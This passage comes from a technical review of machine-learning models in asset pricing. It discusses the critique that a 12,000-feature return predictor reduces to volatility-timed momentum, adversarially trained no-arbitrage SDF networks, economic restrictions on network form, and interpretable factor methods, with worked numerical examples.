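| Macroeconomic uncertainty | −7.5% | 2 years |
| Credit spread | −0.08 percentage points | 2 years |

Didisheim and colleagues also reversed the regression, using later changes in ten economic series to explain the portfolio's return. Changes over the following three years explained 25% of the variation in the return, and changes over the following year explained about 5%. For the Fama–French and momentum factors, the figure was about 5% at every horizon. They summarise the evidence by saying that complex models are more than twice as sensitive to long-run economic activity as simpler ones.

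This evidence on the state test is stronger than any for HML, the standard value factor. The portfolio earned high returns before good times and low returns before bad ones, the pattern that would make investors demand a premium for holding it. The model's only inputs were stock characteristics, so the pattern wasn't built in. The pattern fits theories of "long-run risk", in which investors care about news of the distant future as well as their consumption today.

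The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 31 years of data contain only about ten separate three-year periods and three US recessions. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, since the standard errors allow for correlation over only five months, while neighbouring observations of a three-year change share almost all of their months. A slow decline in the strategy's profits could also coincide by chance with slow changes in the economy.

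A larger problem is that the test concerns variation in returns, not their average, so it doesn't estimate how much of the portfolio's premium comes from its exposure to the economy. Even in hindsight, three-quarters of the variation is unrelated to the ten series. The size of the premium is also hard to reconcile with a risk explanation. The condition E[m·r] = 0 implies that the SDF's standard deviation divided by its mean is at least as large as any portfolio's Sharpe ratio. An annual Sharpe ratio of 3.7 is 1.07 a month, so the SDF's monthly standard deviation would have to exceed its mean. A 0.7% change in consumption over three years looks very small by comparison, unless investors are extremely risk-averse.

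Even if the link to the economy is real, it belongs to the whole portfolio. The 360,000 factors that make it up remain unnamed.

### A complex model that turned out to be momentum

Researchers can easily mistake a mechanical pattern for economic foresight, as an earlier random-feature model shows. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argued that models with more parameters than observations forecast the stock market better than simple ones. In their most striking example, they turned 15 standard predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio and interest rates, into 12,000 random features and trained the model on only the past 12 months of data. Kelly reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.9 relative to holding the market.

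Other researchers quickly challenged the finding, and *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) counted at least six papers disputing it by August 2025. The most informative about the model's economic meaning is *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025), which works out what the model does with its data.

With far more features than months, the forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The weight on each month depends mainly on how much the predictors then resembled the predictors now:

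similarity = exp(−(γ²/2)·d)

where d is the squared distance between the two lists of predictors and γ is 2. Most of the predictors change slowly, so last month usually resembles this month more than last year does. If d is 0.1 for last month and 0.5 for ten months ago, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.37. The forecast therefore leans on the most recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors are twice as volatile, the squared distances are four times as large and the similarities fall to 0.45 and 0.02. The strategy then takes smaller positions.

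Nagel imitated this with a one-line rule:

position = 0.05 × (1/predictor variance) × Σ [(12 − k)/78]·r_{t−k}

The sum runs from k = 0, the latest month, to k = 11, so the weights fall steadily from 15% to 1%. Adding this strategy to the benchmark cut the complex model's alpha by about two-thirds and its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9.

An insignificant alpha doesn't prove that two strategies are the same, so the tests on artificial data matter more. In one, Nagel altered the market's returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data should have stopped trading on momentum, but this one continued, and its alpha turned negative. In another, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the predictors, which destroyed much of their information but kept their persistence and volatility, and the information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

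He also calculated the most a model could learn from 12 months of data. Under the original paper's assumptions about how predictable returns are, a correctly specified model with 12,000 predictors would achieve an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even if returns contained no noise, it would reach only about 0.10.

The strategy tended to leave the stock market before recessions, which its designers said it "learns" to do. Nagel showed that his one-line rule does the same, because it cuts its positions whenever the predictors become volatile. This is a reason for caution about the stock-level model's economic forecasts. Their link with later conditions could also arise from something simpler than an ability to predict them, though no one has yet shown that it does.

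### The replies, and a second translation

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of parameters) from its effective complexity, which a penalty can make much lower.

They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the model no longer made money. This seems to show that the real predictors contained useful information. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removed the changes in volatility that make the strategy scale back. His version of the test kept those changes, and the strategy still made money. His argument is stronger on this point, although his version also preserved any real forecasting power that predictor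 volatility might have.

In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) interpret the forecast even more simply, as tracking the average market return over the past 12 months. Their version of the model includes an intercept, unlike the original. From 1931 to 2020, its alpha relative to the market had a t-statistic of 3.2, which fell to 1.5 once they also controlled for a strategy based on the past average. When they replaced the predictors with blocks of data from randomly chosen periods, the typical Sharpe ratio was higher than with the real predictors. After 1975, neither the model nor the past-average strategy had a significant alpha.

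Nagel describes the model as volatility-timed momentum. Guo and colleagues describe it as the past average, and report that Kelly and Malamud consider predictor volatility a more accurate summary. These are different strategies. Over the full period, the past-average strategy's returns had a correlation of only 0.66 with those of Nagel's rule and 0.42 with those of a pure predictor-volatility strategy. Spanning tests on noisy returns can't determine which description is right, but all three are far simpler than a model with 12,000 features.

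A routine spanning test would also have missed the connection. The original researchers compared their model with a standard momentum strategy and found that their model kept its alpha. Most of the alpha disappeared only after Nagel derived the model's weights and scaled momentum by the volatility of the predictors. As in the timing example above, the benchmark contained the right factor but held it at a fixed weight.

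### Does the translation extend to individual stocks?

Nagel applies the same algebra to the stock-level model of Didisheim and colleagues. If the penalty is negligible, the weight on stock n is roughly

w_n ≈ Σ_s [Σ_j similarity(n now, j in month s)·r_{j,s}]/v_s

The sums run over every training month s and every stock j. Here r_{j,s} is the stock's return after the characteristics being compared are measured, and v_s is large in months when returns were volatile and similar stocks moved together. The model buys stocks that resemble past winners and sells those that resemble past losers, and it gives less weight to months with a large v_s.

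With a 12-month training window, the closest match for a stock is usually the same stock a month or two earlier, so the strategy is again likely to resemble momentum. With 360 months, the model can find matches among thousands of other companies over three decades, and Nagel accepts that it is then probably learning something real. The results support this view, since the stock-level model's Sharpe ratio rose from 1.9 with 12 months of training to 3.7 with 360, whereas the market-timing model did best with 12. Including an ordinary momentum factor among the benchmarks in the spanning regressions also made little difference to the alpha.

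So the name "momentum" does not fit the full stock-level model, but the description of how it works still applies. That description also makes the model easier to understand than its size suggests. As in the linear attention model, the portfolio depends on only one number per training month, or 360 in all. An analyst could trace any position back to the months and stocks that produced it, but this would not explain why stocks of that kind had earned more.

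## What does training a model to rule out arbitrage change?

An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose money and has some chance of making it. If no such trade exists, there is a stochastic discount factor (SDF), M, with E[M·R] = 0 for every excess return R. Researchers can make this condition a network's training objective, so that training reduces pricing errors instead of forecast errors. In historical tests, this has mostly produced better pricing models. The output is a single, well-defined portfolio, but the condition doesn't identify the risks in it.

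### From no arbitrage to the best portfolio

The transformer of Kelly and colleagues used an SDF equal to one minus the return on a portfolio:

M = 1 − w′R

Here w′R adds up each asset's weight times its excess return. Training chose the weights that minimise the average squared SDF, E[(1 − w′R)²]. At the minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference. Setting the derivative for asset i to zero gives

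−2·E[(1 − w′R)·R_i] = 0

which is the pricing condition E[M·R_i] = 0. The weights that minimise the square therefore price every asset exactly.

They also give the highest possible Sharpe ratio. Take any portfolio with average excess return μ and standard deviation σ, and hold k units of it. The average squared SDF is then 1 − 2kμ + k²(μ² + σ²). The best choice of k is μ/(μ² + σ²), which leaves

σ²/(μ² + σ²) = 1/(1 + S²), where S = μ/σ

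The minimum falls as the squared Sharpe ratio S² rises, so the portfolio that minimises the square has the highest Sharpe ratio.

For example, suppose one asset has an average excess return of 8% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 3% with 10%. Their returns are uncorrelated. The best weights are 1.6 and 2.4, and the pricing conditions for the two assets are

0.08 − 1.6 × 0.0464 − 2.4 × 0.0024 = 0

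0.03 − 1.6 × 0.0024 − 2.4 × 0.0109 = 0

Here 0.0464 and 0.0109 are the assets' average squared returns, and 0.0024 is the average product of their returns. The portfolio has an average return of 20% and a standard deviation of 40%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 for the assets separately. An SDF built from the first asset alone would price that asset perfectly but misprice the second by 2.6%.

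### Why the condition always holds in the training data

The same algebra holds when historical averages replace true expectations. The fitted SDF therefore prices its own sample perfectly even when the returns were due to luck, so only tests on new data are informative. Suppose the second asset's 3% was luck and its true average is zero. On new data, the SDF misprices that asset by −2.4%, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 0.32, lower than that of the first asset alone.

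The condition is also weaker than its name suggests. Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2022) note in their *Internet Appendix for Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* that the absence of arbitrage requires a strictly positive SDF, but the formula 1 − w′R doesn't guarantee one. In the example, M turns negative whenever the portfolio gains more than 100%, which is two standard deviations above its average. Even if one of the assets offered a riskless profit, the formula would still satisfy the condition for every asset by setting M to zero.

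In practice, a "no-arbitrage restriction" requires pricing errors to be small. For a short, fixed list of assets, some set of weights always satisfies this requirement in the sample. The restriction limits a neural network much more, because one function of the characteristics has to produce the weights for thousands of stocks every month.

### A network that looks for mispriced portfolios

*Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (Chen, Pelger and Zhu, 2020) is the most detailed study of this approach. It first circulated in 2019 and appeared in *Management Science* in 2024. The results below come from the May 2020 version.

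Investors know companies' characteristics and the state of the economy when they trade, so the pricing condition should hold given that information. This is equivalent to

E[M·R_j·g] = 0

for every stock j and every function g of what investors know at the start of the month. The product R_j·g is the return on a trading strategy. If g is one when a company is small and cheap and zero otherwise, for example, the strategy holds the stock only in those months. There are infinitely many such functions, and researchers have traditionally checked a few, such as those behind the 25 portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market.

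Chen and colleagues let a second network choose the functions. The objective is

min over w, max over g: (1/N)·Σ_j (E[M·R_j·g_j])²

and the model has three main parts:

- **SDF network:** two hidden layers of 64 neurons convert a stock's characteristics and four numbers describing the economy into its portfolio weight.
- **Recurrent network:** an LSTM condenses the histories of 178 economic series into those four numbers, called hidden states.
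- **Adversary:** another network produces eight functions g, using the characteristics and 32 hidden states of its own.

Training first fits the SDF to individual stock returns, with g held constant. It then freezes the SDF and adjusts the adversary to maximize the pricing errors, and finally refits the SDF to reduce them. Further rounds improved the fit only in the training data. A separate network estimates each stock's loading by predicting the product of its return and the SDF portfolio's return.

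Chen and colleagues compare this training with how the field has developed. For example, one researcher proposes the five-factor model, another shows that it misprices portfolios sorted on momentum, and the first adds a momentum factor.

In a small version of the model with only size, book-to-market and investment, the adversary's portfolios are easy to interpret. Their most extreme weights were on small, cheap companies that invest little and, with the opposite sign, on large, expensive companies that invest a lot. These are close to the portfolios Fama and French built by hand. The network found the combinations of these characteristics that are hardest to price, but it did not discover that the characteristics matter, since it was given no others.

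### How well it prices stocks

The data cover US stocks from 1967 to 2016. Requiring complete records for all 46 characteristics left about 10,000 of the 31,000 companies and mostly excluded the very smallest. Chen and colleagues trained the models on the first 20 years, chose their settings on the next five and tested them on 1992–2016 without refitting.

Explained variation in the table is similar to total R². The last column is a similar measure for average returns, calculated as one minus the sum of squared average residuals divided by the sum of squared average returns. In the linear models, the SDF weights are a linear function of the characteristics, chosen to minimise pricing errors with or without a penalty on large coefficients. The forecasting network follows the best design of Gu, Kelly and Xiu and does not use the pricing condition.

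| Model | Sharpe ratio, training years | Sharpe ratio, 1992–2016 | Explained variation, 1992–2016 | Average returns explained, 1992–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama–French five-factor | 1.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Linear SDF, no penalty | 6.2 | 1.5 | 3% | 14% |
| Linear SDF, with penalty | 4.7 | 1.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Forecasting network | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4% | 15% |
| SDF network with adversary | 9.3 | 2.6 | 8% | 23% |

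The drop from 9.3 to 2.6 shows that the training fit is a poor guide to performance on new data. The figures in the last column are also unstable, since the SDF network explained only 1% of average returns in the five validation years.

The forecasting network did no better than the penalised linear model, although it can represent far more complicated patterns. Chen and colleagues conclude that economic structure matters more than flexibility. They argue that a forecasting model is trained to explain monthly variation, most of which carries no premium. Averaging pricing errors over time removes much of that noise.

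In a simulation, Chen and colleagues made each stock's true loading the product of two characteristics, so many loadings were close to zero. The forecasting network's portfolio reached about 95% of the best possible Sharpe ratio, but its loadings explained only 5% of the variation in returns, compared with 13% for the SDF network and 17% for the true loadings. A portfolio can therefore perform well if the model is right about the stocks with extreme loadings, even if it misrepresents the exposures of the rest, so a high Sharpe ratio does not by itself justify interpreting a model's loadings.

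### Is the comparison fair to forecasting?

The Sharpe ratio of 1.5 understates what a forecasting network can do, because Chen and colleagues weighted each stock in proportion to its forecast return, which ignores how stocks move together. In the test years, the resulting portfolio had a correlation of 0.67 with the market, compared with −0.10 for the SDF network's portfolio (Chen, Pelger and Zhu, 2019, *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, slides). It was largely a bet on the stock market as a whole, probably because most forecasts were positive. Chen and colleagues also reproduced the high Sharpe ratios of earlier studies by buying the stocks with the highest forecasts and selling those with the lowest. These ratios fell by about half when they weighted companies by market value.

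IPCA is a harder benchmark. With four or more factors, its best fixed combination had a higher test Sharpe ratio than the SDF network, reaching 3.3 with ten factors. Chen and colleagues suggest that IPCA benefits from extra information about how characteristics are related over time. IPCA was much worse at explaining average returns, with a slightly negative score. Using the adversarial objective to combine the ten IPCA factors raised that score to 21% but lowered the Sharpe ratio to 2.8. So the pricing objective helps explain average returns even when the factors come from another method.

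The network's advantage over the linear model also depends on small companies:

| Stocks used | Linear SDF, with penalty | Forecasting network | SDF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all stocks | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Trained on all, tested on the largest 1,500 or so | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Trained on all, tested on the largest 550 or so | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Trained and tested on the largest 1,500 or so | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

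Once Chen and colleagues trained the linear model on larger companies, it had the same Sharpe ratio as the SDF network. The network still explained more of the variation in these companies' returns (14% against 7%) and more of their average returns (26% against 19%). So for large companies, the nonlinear model's advantage is that it measures exposures better, and an investor would have gained little from using it. None of the Sharpe ratios subtract trading costs, and the test years end before 2017–2022, when the machine-learning models covered earlier did particularly badly.

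Most of the differences between models do not show up in standard test portfolios. The table gives the share of average returns that each model explains for ten portfolios sorted on one characteristic.

| Sorted on | Linear SDF, with penalty | Forecasting network | SDF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Size | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Momentum | 66% | 71% | 93% |
| Last month's return | 45% | 79% | 94% |

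A researcher who tested only on size and value would have concluded that the three models were equally good. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) explains that the choice of test portfolios would not matter if a model were exactly right, because the model would price every portfolio. Every actual model is incomplete, so the choice of portfolios and the weights on their errors determine which failures affect the evaluation. Adversarial training makes that choice systematically, but the choice still depends on the 46 characteristics and the form of the second network.

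### What the fitted SDF responds to

Chen and colleagues measure each characteristic's importance by the average absolute derivative of a stock's weight with respect to it. Last month's return ranked first, followed by unexplained trading volume and momentum. Net operating assets, selling and administrative expenses relative to sales, and size came next, while book-to-market was 16th and investment 25th. The top 20 included characteristics from all six of their categories: past returns, investment, profitability, intangibles, value and trading frictions.

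In the forecasting network, nearly all of the 14 highest-ranked characteristics were past returns or trading frictions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network concentrated on illiquid penny stocks. The pricing objective gives a ranking that overlaps more with the traditional factors, partly because the adversary's portfolios also draw on all six categories of characteristics. The penalised linear model spread importance just as widely, which suggests that the breadth comes from the objective rather than the network.

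Grouping the leading characteristics into themes remains a matter of judgement. The 2019 slides summarise them as "price trends, profitability, and capital structure variables" in one place and "price trends and liquidity" in another.

The economic series were close to equal in importance, as one would expect if they all reflect a few common movements. The federal funds rate and the typical bid-ask spread stood out. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all 178 series directly, mostly as changes over the latest month, the test Sharpe ratios fell sharply. One month's growth doesn't show whether the economy is in a boom or a recession, and the irrelevant series added noise. The LSTM retains the history, and with its hidden states the Sharpe ratio was about 10% higher than with no economic data. Replacing the adversary's portfolios with individual stocks lowered the Sharpe ratio by about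 20%.

The four hidden states move in cycles, and the third and fourth peak during US recessions. This is relevant to the state test from the first section because the SDF weights depend on variables that follow the business cycle. But the evidence is a graph of one of nine training runs, and the test years include only two recessions. Chen and colleagues could not average the states across runs because the states have the same rotation problem as latent factors. Even if the inputs follow the business cycle, the SDF portfolio may not lose money in recessions.

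### Straight lines and interactions

When Chen and colleagues changed one characteristic and held the others at their averages, the SDF weight followed nearly a straight line for most characteristics, although they had expected strongly curved effects. The main exceptions were last month's return and momentum, whose effects were steeper at the extremes. The near-linearity helps explain why linear factors do so well on portfolios sorted on a single characteristic, and it lets a reader summarise most one-at-a-time effects with a slope.

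Characteristics affect the weights in less simple ways when combined. Book-to-market had a very different effect on the weights of small companies than on those of large ones. The largest positive weights went to stocks with a low return in the previous month, a high return over the past year and unusually high trading volume, and the largest negative weights went to stocks with the opposite of all three. Stocks that had done badly over both periods, or well over both, had weights close to zero whatever their volume.

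An economist could try to explain that pattern, for instance as a temporary price drop in a company whose prospects are improving. But 46 characteristics form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and a list of slopes omits all of them.

### Portfolio sorting as a network layer

Feng, Polson and Xu (2019), in *Deep Learning in Characteristics-Sorted Factor Models*, stay closer to the traditional procedure. They observe that sorting stocks and buying one end while selling the other is itself a nonlinear function, which turns characteristics into positions of 1, 0 or −1. A value factor is then a very shallow network with one input. Their deep version first combines many characteristics into new ones and sorts on those:

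W_{t−1} = H(z_{t−1}) and f_t = W_{t−1}·r_t

where z lists the characteristics, H is the network including the sort, W holds the portfolio weights and r the stock returns.

In the first section's example of six invented companies, the extra layer changes which companies the factor sells. A factor that sorts on book-to-market alone buys Alder and Birch, sells Elm and Fir, and returns 2.25%. If the network instead sorts on the book-to-market rank minus half the size rank, Alder and Birch still rank highest, but Dogwood, a large company, falls below Elm. The factor then sells Dogwood and Fir and returns 1.25%.

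Training adjusts the combination to minimise

(1/NT)·Σ(R − R̂)² + λ·(1/N)·Σα²

Here R̂ is the return that the factors account for and α is an asset's average error. Ordinary factor models minimise only the first term. The second term penalises errors that don't average out, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is too large, the factors stop explaining how stocks move together, and if it is too small, the pricing errors remain.

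R̂ also includes a benchmark such as the CAPM or the Fama–French factors, so a new factor lowers the training objective only if it explains something the benchmark does not. Training therefore includes a kind of spanning test. Using 62 characteristics of the 3,000 largest US stocks over 45 years, Feng and colleagues report smaller pricing errors, including on portfolios they had not used for training, and a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the benchmark's.

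They call the result a "white box". That is accurate for the steps, because anyone can list the companies a deep factor buys and sells and see why the sort put each one there. Naming the factor is harder. The description "companies that score highly on a learned mixture of 62 characteristics" does not connect it to any one idea, and a mixture with several layers has no single set of weights to report.

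### Principal components that also fit average returns

Feng and colleagues took their objective from Martin Lettau and Markus Pelger, who had added the same charge to principal components analysis. Ordinary principal components come from the matrix of average products of returns, which equals the covariance matrix plus the products of the average returns. The extra term multiplies the second part by 1 + λ:

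Cov(r) + (1 + λ)·r̄·r̄′

where r̄ lists the average returns. The method then takes the leading directions of this matrix as usual.

Suppose two portfolios are uncorrelated. The first has an average monthly return of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 5%, and the second has an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%. Ordinary principal component analysis gives almost all of the first factor's weight to the first portfolio, which varies more but earns less, so the factor's annualized Sharpe ratio is 0.14. With λ = 99, the diagonal entries of the matrix are 25 + 4 = 29 and 4 + 25 = 29, and the off-diagonal entries are 10. The first factor now weights the two portfolios equally, and its Sharpe ratio rises to 0.45.

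The adjustment finds factors that ordinary principal component analysis would discard because they explain little variation. Chen and colleagues describe their method as extending the same intuition to nonlinear models. The adjustment doesn't make the factors easier to name. In this example it makes them harder to name, because the original first factor was nearly one portfolio and the adjusted one is an even mixture of two.

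### Equivalent objectives, different answers

In theory, minimising pricing errors and maximising the Sharpe ratio lead to the same stochastic discount factor. Duraj and Giesecke (2025), in *Deep Learning for Corporate Bonds*, tried both on US corporate bonds, using about 39,000 bonds from 1973 to 2020 along with issuers' accounts and economic series. The two objectives gave similar Sharpe ratios for 40 bond portfolios, but for individual bonds, maximising the Sharpe ratio usually gave higher ones on new data. The model with the highest Sharpe ratio, 1.00, explained only 12% of the variation in returns and 18% of average returns, while models that minimised pricing errors explained up to 23% and 45%, respectively.

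Duraj and Giesecke had not expected a divergence. It matters for interpretation because the two networks assign different exposures to the same bonds, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer either. With finite data, the estimated SDF partly reflects how the researcher chose to measure success. The value of economic data also depended on the measure, since removing the data always reduced the variation and average returns explained but sometimes slightly raised the Sharpe ratio.

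Zhu and colleagues, whose trading model restricts attention to predetermined links between stocks, point out that a factor can satisfy the pricing condition and still leave residuals almost as volatile as the original returns. Pricing errors concern only averages, so a model can have small ones without explaining much about why stocks move together. The training of their model therefore also takes account of how much variation the factor leaves unexplained.

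Recent work supports the idea that the restriction improves estimates even without neural networks. *SDF Based Portfolio Choice* (Priestley and Schneider, 2026) estimates expected returns from assets' covariances with an SDF instead of from their past averages. The resulting portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios on new data than equal weighting or traditional optimisation, with lower turnover. This held even for SDFs based only on economic quantities. Covariances are easier to estimate than averages, which is also why Chen and colleagues estimate their loadings from products of returns.

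### An SDF without named factors

The main advantage of an SDF for interpretation is that it doesn't depend on how the factors are rotated, because rotation doesn't change the best portfolio an investor can build from them. Two researchers who fit SDFs to the same stocks are therefore estimating the same object and can compare their estimates directly.

Different fits of the network produce fairly similar stochastic discount factors (SDFs). When Chen and colleagues retrained their network with the same design, the new SDF portfolio had a correlation of 0.87 with the original. Three other designs gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.84, with almost the same test Sharpe ratios. Refitting every year lowered the correlation to 0.70. They conclude that they are "discovering the same economic model", but a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unshared, and 0.70 leaves about half,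 so a detailed explanation of one fitted SDF might not apply to another.

The no-arbitrage restriction also makes it possible to reject candidate SDFs. If a fixed-weight combination of the five Fama–French factors were the SDF, no other portfolio would have an alpha when regressed on these factors. The network's portfolio had a monthly alpha with a t-statistic of about 13, and only the profitability factor had a significant coefficient. The portfolio's correlations with the five factors ranged from −0.10 to 0.17.

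That regression rules out one set of names for the SDF but doesn't provide another. The SDF combines every source of premium in a single return series, so it doesn't separate what the portfolio earns from reversal, momentum, profitability and their interactions. Splitting the series into factors brings back the rotation problem. The pricing condition also holds whether the premia compensate investors for risk or result from investors' mistakes.

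## Can economic structure be built into the model itself?

The no-arbitrage condition restricts a model's output but not how the network produces it. Researchers can also restrict the model's form by fixing the sign of an effect, letting each factor draw on only one group of characteristics, or routing every forecast through quantities that already have names. Such restrictions often reduce accuracy only slightly and sometimes improve it. They make models much easier to label, but most of the labels come from the researcher's design, and a factor or layer doesn't always match its name. Some of the best evidence comes from options rather than stocks.

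### Fixing the direction of an effect

The investment-based theory from the first section predicts that, among companies with equal expected profits, those that invest more have lower expected returns. A researcher can require a network's forecast g to follow this pattern:

∂g/∂(investment) ≤ 0 for every stock

The forecast then never rises with investment while the other inputs stay the same. One way to impose such a sign is to add a penalty to the training objective:

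κ·Σ max(0, ∂g/∂x)²

where x is the input and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Stocks with the right sign add nothing to the sum.

The small loading network from the second section shows why a penalty is no guarantee. Its formula is

loading = 0.3 + 0.9·max(0, book-to-market − size − 0.4) + 0.5·max(0, size + 0.2)

Suppose a theory implies that the loading never rises with size. The slope is −0.9 for Alder, zero for Elm and +0.5 for the other four companies, so the penalty, which is the sum of the squared positive slopes, is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. Training can lower the penalty to 0.25 by halving the last coefficient, but the loading still rises with size for the same four companies. If the violation improves the fit enough, some of it will remain. The penalty also covers only the companies in the training data, so the slope can have the wrong sign for others.

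An architecture can rule out the violation. If the researcher writes the two coefficients as exp(u) and −exp(v) and lets training choose u and v, the first coefficient is always positive and the second always negative. The loading then cannot rise with size, as long as the weights inside the two neurons are unchanged.

Kratsios, Limmer and colleagues (2026), in *AFNO*, studied this difference for option prices. A European call option is the right to buy a stock at a set price, the strike, on a set date. Suppose a network prices calls with strikes of $90, $100 and $110 at $14, $9 and $3. At these prices, a trader who buys the $90 and $110 calls and sells two $100 calls receives $1 today and cannot lose money at expiry. The price must be a convex function of the strike to rule out this arbitrage, which here means that the $100 call can cost at most $8.50. A pricing error of just over 50 cents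 can therefore create an arbitrage.

Kratsios and colleagues prove that standard networks for this task have parameter settings that produce prices allowing arbitrage. Correcting the prices afterward doesn't always work, because there may be no nearest set of arbitrage-free prices, much as there is no largest number below one. Their network outputs a weighted average of price surfaces that are each free of arbitrage. An average of convex curves is convex, so the output satisfies the convexity condition at every parameter setting. They also prove that the network can approximate any sufficiently regular relationship between its inputs and arbitrage-free prices, so in principle the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy.

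Arbitrage does not determine whether small companies' stocks should return more than big companies', so a restriction on the sign of that relationship has to come from a theory or from past returns, which makes it less certain than one based on arbitrage. Latent factors estimated under the requirement that average returns rise or fall steadily across ten sorted portfolios have had higher Sharpe ratios and smaller pricing errors on new data than ordinary principal components. But such a requirement can exclude real patterns. In the forecasting network of Gu, Kelly and Xiu, the relationship between volatility and expected return among small companies was hump-shaped, which a monotonic network could not reproduce.

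A reader of a sign-restricted model knows the direction of each effect without plotting it, but that direction is not evidence for the theory because the researcher imposed it. *Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data* (2026), a presentation on option pricing, says shape constraints offer "limited economic insights".

### Why a false restriction can improve forecasts

An economic restriction can make a model more accurate even if the theory behind it is false, so better accuracy doesn't prove the theory. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (Niu, Su and Yang, 2026) derives the conditions under which a restriction lowers prediction error. A restriction usually makes the estimates less noisy because it leaves less for the data to determine, but a false one also biases them. A false restriction still lowers prediction error on average if it reduces variance by more than it increases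 squared bias.

Building a false theory into a model can still improve its forecasts when data are limited. Suppose a characteristic has a variance of one, and each unit of it raises a stock's expected return by 0.2 percentage points a month. Monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%. With n independent observations, an unrestricted estimate of the slope has an expected squared error of 100/n. A theory that wrongly sets the slope to zero has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 whatever the sample size, so it forecasts better until there are more than 2,500 independent observations. Stock databases contain millions of monthly returns, but stocks rise and fall together, so the number of independent observations is far smaller.

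A true restriction can also make estimates less accurate in a particular sample. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the true coefficients are 3 and 3, and the best fit to the data is −2 and 2. The model already restricts both coefficients to at least −1, so the estimates become −1 and 2, with a squared error of 16 + 1 = 17. Adding the true restriction that the first coefficient is at least as large as the second changes the estimates to 0 and 0 and raises the error to 9 + 9 = 18. The first estimate moves closer to its true value, but the second moves further away.

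### One factor for each group of characteristics

A different kind of restriction limits which characteristics a factor can use. Jiao, Zhou and colleagues (*Interpretable Factors of Firm Characteristics*, 2025) applied this to IPCA, whose loadings normally use all the characteristics. They divided 94 characteristics into 13 clusters, using both economic judgement and an algorithm that groups similar characteristics. Each factor's loading depends only on the characteristics in its own cluster. Excluding the constant, only 94 of the 94 × 13 = 1,222 possible coefficients can be nonzero.

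These zeros also remove most of the rotation problem. If one factor's loading uses only valuation ratios and another's uses only size measures, replacing the two factors with their sum and difference would give loadings that use both groups, which the model doesn't allow. The factors can still change scale or sign.

The four factors with the highest Sharpe ratios were operating illiquidity, return volatility, operating efficiency, and size and illiquidity. The value and investment factors had relatively low Sharpe ratios, although economists have developed much more theory about them. The Fama–French and q-factor models explained only the factors with low Sharpe ratios and left large, significant alphas for those with the highest.

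Jiao and colleagues report that the grouped model's Sharpe ratios on new data were similar to or better than those of ordinary IPCA. They found that both the economic judgement and the clustering algorithm contributed to this result, but that simply having fewer coefficients did not. This is some evidence that the groups reflect real structure in returns.

How much grouping characteristics hurts the model depends on whether the groups are right. Market value could belong with size, liquidity or value, but the model allows it in only one cluster. The value-like first factor in the original IPCA study combined total assets and market value. A grouped model could reproduce that factor only if both characteristics were in the same cluster.

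Factor names built into the model are more dependable than names researchers attach to latent factors after training, as in *The Fundamental Structure of Risk*, because a "volatility" loading can't depend on profitability. They still don't explain why volatile stocks earn the returns they do.

*Interpretable Sparse Proximate Factors for Large Dimensions* removes weights after estimating the factors. Keeping only the assets with the largest loadings, usually 5% to 10% of all assets, is enough to reproduce a factor almost perfectly. With 400 portfolios, that would leave 20 to 40 to describe. The result doesn't require most of the true loadings to be zero, so the underlying factor may also include assets that were dropped.

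### Trees and curves

Trees divide stocks into portfolios through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In the first section's example, a tree could separate the three small companies from the three big ones, then split each group by book-to-market. The second split would separate Alder and Cedar from Elm among the small companies, and Birch from Dogwood and Fir among the big ones. The cheaper small companies return 2.5% and the expensive one −1.0%, while the cheaper big company returns 1.5% and the expensive ones 1.0%. A reader can see that value mattered more among small companies that month, which a single slope on book-to-market would hide.

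*Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) describes two recent methods, Panel Trees and Asset Pricing Trees, that choose how to split stocks by their characteristics so that the resulting portfolios reach a high Sharpe ratio or span the SDF. Standard factor models price these portfolios much less accurately than ordinary sorted portfolios. Each portfolio has an exact description, such as "small, then cheap, then low past return", but the number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the depth of the tree. A tree with four levels has 16 final groups, and choosing one of ten characteristics at each level gives 10,000 possible sequences.

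Kolmogorov–Arnold networks try to make the network's functions readable instead. In place of one fixed activation function, they learn a separate curve for each connection and add up the results:

output = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Each curve has one input, so a researcher can plot it. If x₁ were book-to-market, the plot of c₁ would show the ratio's whole effect on the output, including any bends.

Wang and Singh (2024), in *KAN based Autoencoders for Factor Models*, used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) to compute the loadings in a conditional autoencoder. They tested the model on US stocks from 2000 to 2016.

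| Factors | Total R², ordinary | Total R², with curves | Predictive R², ordinary | Predictive R², with curves | Sharpe ratio, ordinary | Sharpe ratio, with curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.06% | 11.02% | 0.202% | 0.203% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
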